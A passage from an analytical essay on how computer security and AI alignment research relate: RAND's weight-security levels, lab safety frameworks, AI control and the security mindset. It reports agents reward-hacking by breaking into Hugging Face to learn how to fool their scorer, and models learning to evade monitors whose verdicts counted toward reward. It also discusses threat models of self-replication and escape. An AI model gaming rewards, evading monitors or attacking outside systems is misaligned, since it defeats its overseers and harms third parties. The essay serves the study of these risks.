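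Amodei bases his argument on how agents tend to behave rather than on a specific attack path. July's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and he asks what more capable agents with the same tendency would do. An alignment researcher could tell Martin that hardly anyone would have written down the path those agents took, through flaws that nobody knew about. A stronger model would be dangerous largely because it could find paths that people had missed, so the lack of a known path today is little evidence that such a model would be safe.

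That is a good reason not to feel safe, but it doesn't support a date. The same reasoning would fit a takeover in six months, six years or never, so Amodei needed more evidence to arrive at 6 to 12 months. He may have had private evidence from Anthropic's models. Publishing a complete plan for seizing the internet would be irresponsible, but he could have shown one to a few outside experts and asked them whether it was plausible.

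People didn't always take the side their profession would suggest. *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity* (O'Neil, 2026) rejects stories in which agents obey perfectly until they control everything and then kill everyone. O'Neil believes that agents could take down the internet, because real ones constantly make mistakes and break into things to reach their goals. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about AI risk write, *beware of non evidence based argumentation* objects that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, relies almost entirely on narrative.

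Amodei has also asked for evidence before action. He writes that slowing AI down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people much. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Alignment researchers who want to understand dangerous models before anyone builds them would presumably disagree.

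The more a precaution costs, the more evidence it should need. A 1% chance of $300 billion in damage is an expected loss of $3 billion. That would justify a serious effort to get insecure TV boxes off the market, which would be worth doing anyway because of human criminals. Slowing down a whole industry costs far more, so justifying it would take either better evidence for the 1% or a much larger possible loss. After three months of revelations about rogue agents, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought it reasonable to consider AI that spreads by itself. She said of its likelihood that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed", which is true but leaves a very wide range of probabilities.

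With the October study, Anthropic tried to fill in part of the path. Martin called it an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap TVs did not amount to a security crisis. He had already asked in September how a swarm would break in, persist and escape the police. The study was strongest on computing power, which Tait and Lee had raised as an objection, but its main test left out some of the security steps that Martin cared about.

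Thickstun had asked for theoretical evidence of replication. Experimental evidence appeared within three weeks of his remark, and the earlier work on clusters had already provided some. His point about the smartest models still holds, because nobody has shown one running outside a data centre.

### Forecasts and dismissals that can be checked

Claims about what models can't do have become outdated quickly. Hutchins's tests of ChatGPT were sound, but he treated the idea of an unskilled hacker using AI as a joke, and by 2026 people were describing real ones. Stenberg's assessment held up better because, although he had seen no good AI bug reports by January 2024, he expected them to arrive eventually.

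Tait's claim of "zero chance" has held up so far, mainly because he limited it to Anthropic's most capable models. It is less useful as advice, because small models keep getting better and someone who heard only that the supercomputers stay in data centres might not have thought about TV boxes.

The security field's habit of asking for evidence has worked well against exaggerated claims about the present. Beaumont quickly saw that AI had not driven 80% of ransomware attacks, and alignment researchers' arguments about future models would not have helped with that. The habit is less useful for anticipating attacks that have not yet happened. People who wanted to see agents attack an outside company before taking the possibility seriously saw it happen in July, when agents attacked Hugging Face.

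Alignment researchers deserve some credit for anticipating what happened in July. For years they had expected trained systems to game their scores in ways that nobody intended, and OpenAI's agents tried to do so together. But the researchers had not predicted a date or a mechanism that Hugging Face could have used to protect itself, and the agents showed little sign of scheming. There is no real example yet of a model copying itself to thousands of computers, as in Coxon's scenario.

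Ptacek's forecast about AI and vulnerability research was more accurate than most, judging by the surge in confirmed flaws in curl. Like Amodei, he relied on a trend, but he also explained which steps of the job a model could do and why, so other researchers could dispute each one. These few famous cases suggest that a forecast is more useful when it explains how the outcome would come about as well as citing a trend, though they can't settle which standard is better.

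Amodei's 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027. If no takeover happens in that period, that won't prove him wrong, because he said only that a swarm could be capable of one, and agents might never use that ability. Zhou and Freeman's prediction is easier to disprove, because they specified a model size, a task and a date (the end of December 2026).

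## What each field has borrowed from the other

The argument over Amodei's botnet made security and alignment seem to have less in common than they do. Alignment researchers had been borrowing ideas from security for years before ChatGPT came out, and security teams have recently begun to borrow from alignment. The ideas often changed as they moved from one field to the other.

### The security mindset

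In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) explained that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. His example was an ant farm he once opened with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card to post to the company with an address. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier thought it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anybody he named. He also described a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, then wondered who else could have driven it away.

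Some readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One commenter, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly study failures nobody intends, such as a flood weakening the soil under a building, while security people study failures that someone causes on purpose.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, applied the idea to AI in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is a dialogue in which a security professional named Coral explains why secure software is so hard to write. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10<sup>2400</sup> possible inputs. Suppose that 10<sup>100</sup> of them make it misbehave. The chance that a random input is one of these is

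10<sup>100</sup> / 10<sup>2400</sup> = 10<sup>−2300</sup>

The program would handle a billion random inputs a second until the end of the universe without failing, but an attacker who understands it may still find an input that breaks it. Coral, a character in Yudkowsky's dialogue, adds that the search itself is what matters, whether or not an enemy is doing it. Yudkowsky uses this point to extend the argument from hackers to AI.

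Coral also separates the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia". An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will steal the file of passwords, so they encrypt it and hide the key. Coral would store only a one-way hash of each password, so that the design doesn't depend on keeping the file secret. A hash is a scrambled version of the password that the computer can check a login against but can't turn back into the original.

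Yudkowsky wanted AI designs to drop assumptions in the same way. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve dangerously fast overnight, he answered that nobody should have to guess. The system should measure its own improvement and, after a set amount, pause until a programmer has checked it. It should also wait for an operator to approve any new ability, so that safety doesn't depend on how quickly the operator can press a stop button.

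This advice is sensible even for someone who thinks a sudden leap is very unlikely. But it doesn't remove its assumption as completely as the hash does, because waiting for a "yes" helps only if the operator reads the question. Most testers in Anthropic's permission experiment let a dangerous command through.

Alignment researchers adopted the security community's habit of imagining failures but not its habit of demonstrating them. The student in Schneier's essay could have tested the flaw by returning to the dealership and giving another customer's name, but nobody could attack the AI in Yudkowsky's example, because nobody had built it. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, treats the mindset as most important for very new kinds of system, whose builders have to invent their own best practices. Worries about such systems are also the hardest to check.

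### Pope's objection

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) doubted that intuitions from security are much use for understanding AI. Pope pointed out that machine learning models can still work after changes that would ruin a secure system. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a trained network and lose little performance, or combine two skills by adding together the changes that learning each one made to the model's weights. Rearranging the steps of a cryptographic protocol like that would probably produce nonsense or a security hole.

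Pope's main objection was that training usually has no adversary. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers study it and find ways around it. Pope considered a training method that produces a model with good values 99% of the time very close to a full solution, because the training algorithm does not adapt to defeat the method. He accepted that users attack models with jailbreaks and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he thought researchers should aim to avoid creating such an AI rather than try to build something that could withstand it.

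He also denied that good values require resistance to every possible input. Torture or starvation could make almost any decent person behave badly, and nobody concludes from this that all people have bad values. This is a fair point about values, but it is less reassuring about products, because an attacker can more or less try a million approaches on the same chatbot and wipe its memory after each one, which is impossible with a person.

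Yudkowsky had partly anticipated the claim about adversaries by defining the problem as search, since training can find a flaw in the score even when nothing intends harm. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* goes further and argues that a model seeking influence would also do well in training, because a high score is a good way to get influence. The writer admits not knowing how often training would produce such a model.

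Baker and colleagues' experiment helps to show where the analogy holds. Their models adapted to a monitor when its verdict counted towards the reward, much as attackers adapt to a filter. Training gave the models no incentive to evade the monitor while its verdict stayed out of the reward. So security intuitions fit any check that a developer trains against, but Pope's position is stronger for checks that the developer keeps separate from training.

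His 99% is also less reassuring once many developers use the method. If each of 20 new models independently has a 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance that at least one does is about 18%.

In 2023 Pope observed that ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how to fool their own scorer. This is consistent with his argument, because he had said that a misaligned AI would make the problem adversarial. But it means that people who run such agents need the security mindset, even if they reject it as a guide to training. The break-in is much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's doubt that anyone can train a model to have good values, because that depends on how often ordinary training goes wrong.

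### Why alignment researchers care about theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A thief who copies them escapes the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers, and can often train the model to stop refusing requests. Lahav and Nevo, who co-wrote the best-known report on the subject, conclude in their talk *The AI Security Landscape* that "you can't be safe if you're not secure". Even a perfect solution to alignment would protect only the copies that nobody had tampered with.

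*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and military takeover. One needs only a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker control of the computer it is plugged into. The report also defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
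|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, least privilege |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
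| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use, eight independent layers |

The limit on how fast data can leave exploits the size of the weights. If they take up *W* bytes and the hardware lets out at most *r* bytes a second, copying them takes at least

*t* = *W* / *r*

Copying out two terabytes at one megabyte a second would take about 23 days, which would give defenders time to notice. The same limit would slow down a model that tried to copy itself out, although RAND was concerned with human thieves. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits were extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly hamper legitimate use.

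The number of layers matters less than whether they are independent. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Coral mocks the idea of hiding seven keys in seven places, because an intruder who has found two of them has probably found a way to read the whole disk. Suppose that each of *n* layers fails with probability *q*, and that a shared flaw defeats all of them at once with probability *c*. Then

*P*(breach) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*<sup>*n*</sup>

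With *q* = 10% and *c* = 1%, the chance of a breach is 2% with two layers and still 1% with eight. Most further protection would have to come from finding the shared flaw.

RAND said SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lowest two levels but not about the top. Some thought SL3 would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

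### How laboratories use the levels

AI companies quickly adopted the levels as a vocabulary but have been slower to make binding commitments to them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company now argues that some of its promises make sense only if competitors match them, since a careful company that stopped alone would fall behind.

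Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons and for models that could automate AI research. It doesn't commit Anthropic to reaching SL4 unilaterally. The company promises to maintain its existing protections and fund unusual security research projects.

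Google DeepMind (2025) attached recommended security levels to its own capability thresholds. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version raised the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company accept less than the recommended level if its security at least matches what others apply to similar models. If every company used that exception, they could all settle at the same low level.

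Model weights haven't always had even SL2's protection. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, but that this would probably become rarer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* was an attempt in May 2026 to turn the top level into a standard for data centres.

The security levels have been useful mainly because they let people without technical training ask a precise question. A minister can ask whether a company could keep out a foreign intelligence service, and an expert can check an answer such as "we're at SL3." The levels don't address models whose developers publish the weights, such as the one PromptLock used.

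They also don't cover the knowledge needed to build a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the scheme to research methods and found 44 ways to steal them. Someone can reveal a method in a short conversation, so limits on data transfer do little to protect it. Stricter secrecy might help, but it would make the work harder for outsiders to evaluate.

### Safe even if nobody can trust the model

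Security and alignment researchers can share the principle that the system around a model should stay safe even if nobody can trust the model, whatever the reason it misbehaves. Rescorla's advice to treat a model as "maximally malicious" is a security version of this principle, and CaMeL applies it to planted text. Alignment researchers call their version AI control.

Let *A* be everything that the surrounding system allows the model to do, and let *h*(*a*) be the harm from doing *a*. Then, whatever the model chooses,

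harm ≤ max<sub>*a* ∈ *A*</sub> *h*(*a*)

The formula doesn't include the model's reasons for acting. If the email assistant can send the price list only to people the manager has approved, the file stays within that group, whether the assistant tries to send it elsewhere because a stranger's hidden text deceived it or because it is trying too hard to get a signature by Friday. Like Coral's hash, the design doesn't depend on a disputed assumption.

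In this formula, *a* has to stand for a series of actions, because steps that look harmless alone can cause harm together. MIRI quotes a case from the blog Freedom to Tinker. Companies that wanted no replies to their emails used a return address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. They must have assumed that messages sent there went nowhere, but somebody registered the domain and began receiving their undeliverable mail, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

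The principle protects less as a model takes on more work. An assistant that negotiates with suppliers has to send them prices, and an agent that maintains a network must be able to change it. The most harmful action in *A* may be the same kind of action as the most useful one, in which case a rule can't remove the harmful action without also removing the useful one.

Anthropic sees the danger of misalignment in AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets". It expects the problem to appear first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained and what evidence people see about their safety. It recommends dividing up access, reviewing code and monitoring what models do. It also recommends gathering evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage, which bears on whether they can be trusted.

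Google DeepMind lets that evidence carry even more weight. At its lower threshold for misalignment risk, it can accept a model either because its safeguards are good enough or because the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies. The second option may be reasonable for a model with modest abilities, but it relies on tests that a model might recognise as tests.

Companies can also monitor a model they can't restrict. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for trouble. If the searching AI has the same flaw as the AI it monitors, the two resemble Coral's keys, and *c* in the formula for layers could be large. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had a version of this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of an attack it had taken part in. Using a different model or having people check a sample would help, but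 people's time is limited and different models may still make the same mistakes.

### How the words changed

Security practitioners build a threat model around an adversary, but Anthropic uses the term for "the specific ways that models might pose threats". The attacker can be an outsider with stolen weights, but it can also be the product itself, as when a model sabotages its developer's research.

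The term "insider" has also widened to include AI systems. Anthropic wants its logs to reveal worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Much of the security field's practice for employees works for AI agents too, since a company can limit an agent's access and require a second approval for sensitive changes. RAND suggests occasional integrity tests for employees at SL4. A company could run thousands of such tests on an agent, but they may be less useful there because the agent might learn to recognise them.

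Terms have also moved from alignment into security. OWASP's entry on rogue agents brought the term "misalignment" into guidance for software developers, and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in listed reward hacking among the causes. The term "reward hacking" helps an incident team decide what evidence to preserve. Someone investigating an ordinary break-in might never ask for the scoring code or training records, but without them it would be hard to explain why agents that already had the right answers attacked another company.

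A new term can also lead investigators to stop too early, as "human error" sometimes does after a plane crash. "Reward hacking" describes what the agents were doing but not why they could reach the internet or why nobody was reading their reasoning. Anyone who uses the term in a report should also say which score the agents were pursuing, how they expected to raise it, and which control failed to stop them. Dullien would probably still dislike the word "pursuing", but engineers could check the rest.

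### People in both fields

The RAND report shows how far the two groups already overlapped by 2024. RAND thanked the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, as well as Jason Clinton, who ran security at Anthropic, and Phil Venables, who ran it at Google Cloud. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, is the chief executive of the security company Irregular, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The field was still small when Lahav joked in his talk with Nevo that a search for "AI security" on Wikipedia suggested airport security.

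The people in charge of security, responsibility and alignment at Google DeepMind jointly presented the company's 2025 AI safety framework, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Zico Kolter, introduced in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* as a machine learning researcher, founded the security company Gray Swan and sits on OpenAI's board.

People with several roles can explain one field to the other, but they may also have to judge their friends or competitors. Gray Swan tests models from companies that compete with OpenAI. Its published results give no sign of favouritism, since they ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of its rivals. Guerrero-Saade blamed OpenAI despite his seat on one of its councils. Two examples can't show that such ties are harmless, and readers should know about the ties when they weigh an evaluation.

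The two professions can also want opposite things inside a laboratory. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that model weights can't be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The report suggests a compromise in which staff use the weights through software that makes them hard to copy. That would suit most work, but an alignment researcher who studies how a model works internally may need the kind of access the software is meant to prevent.
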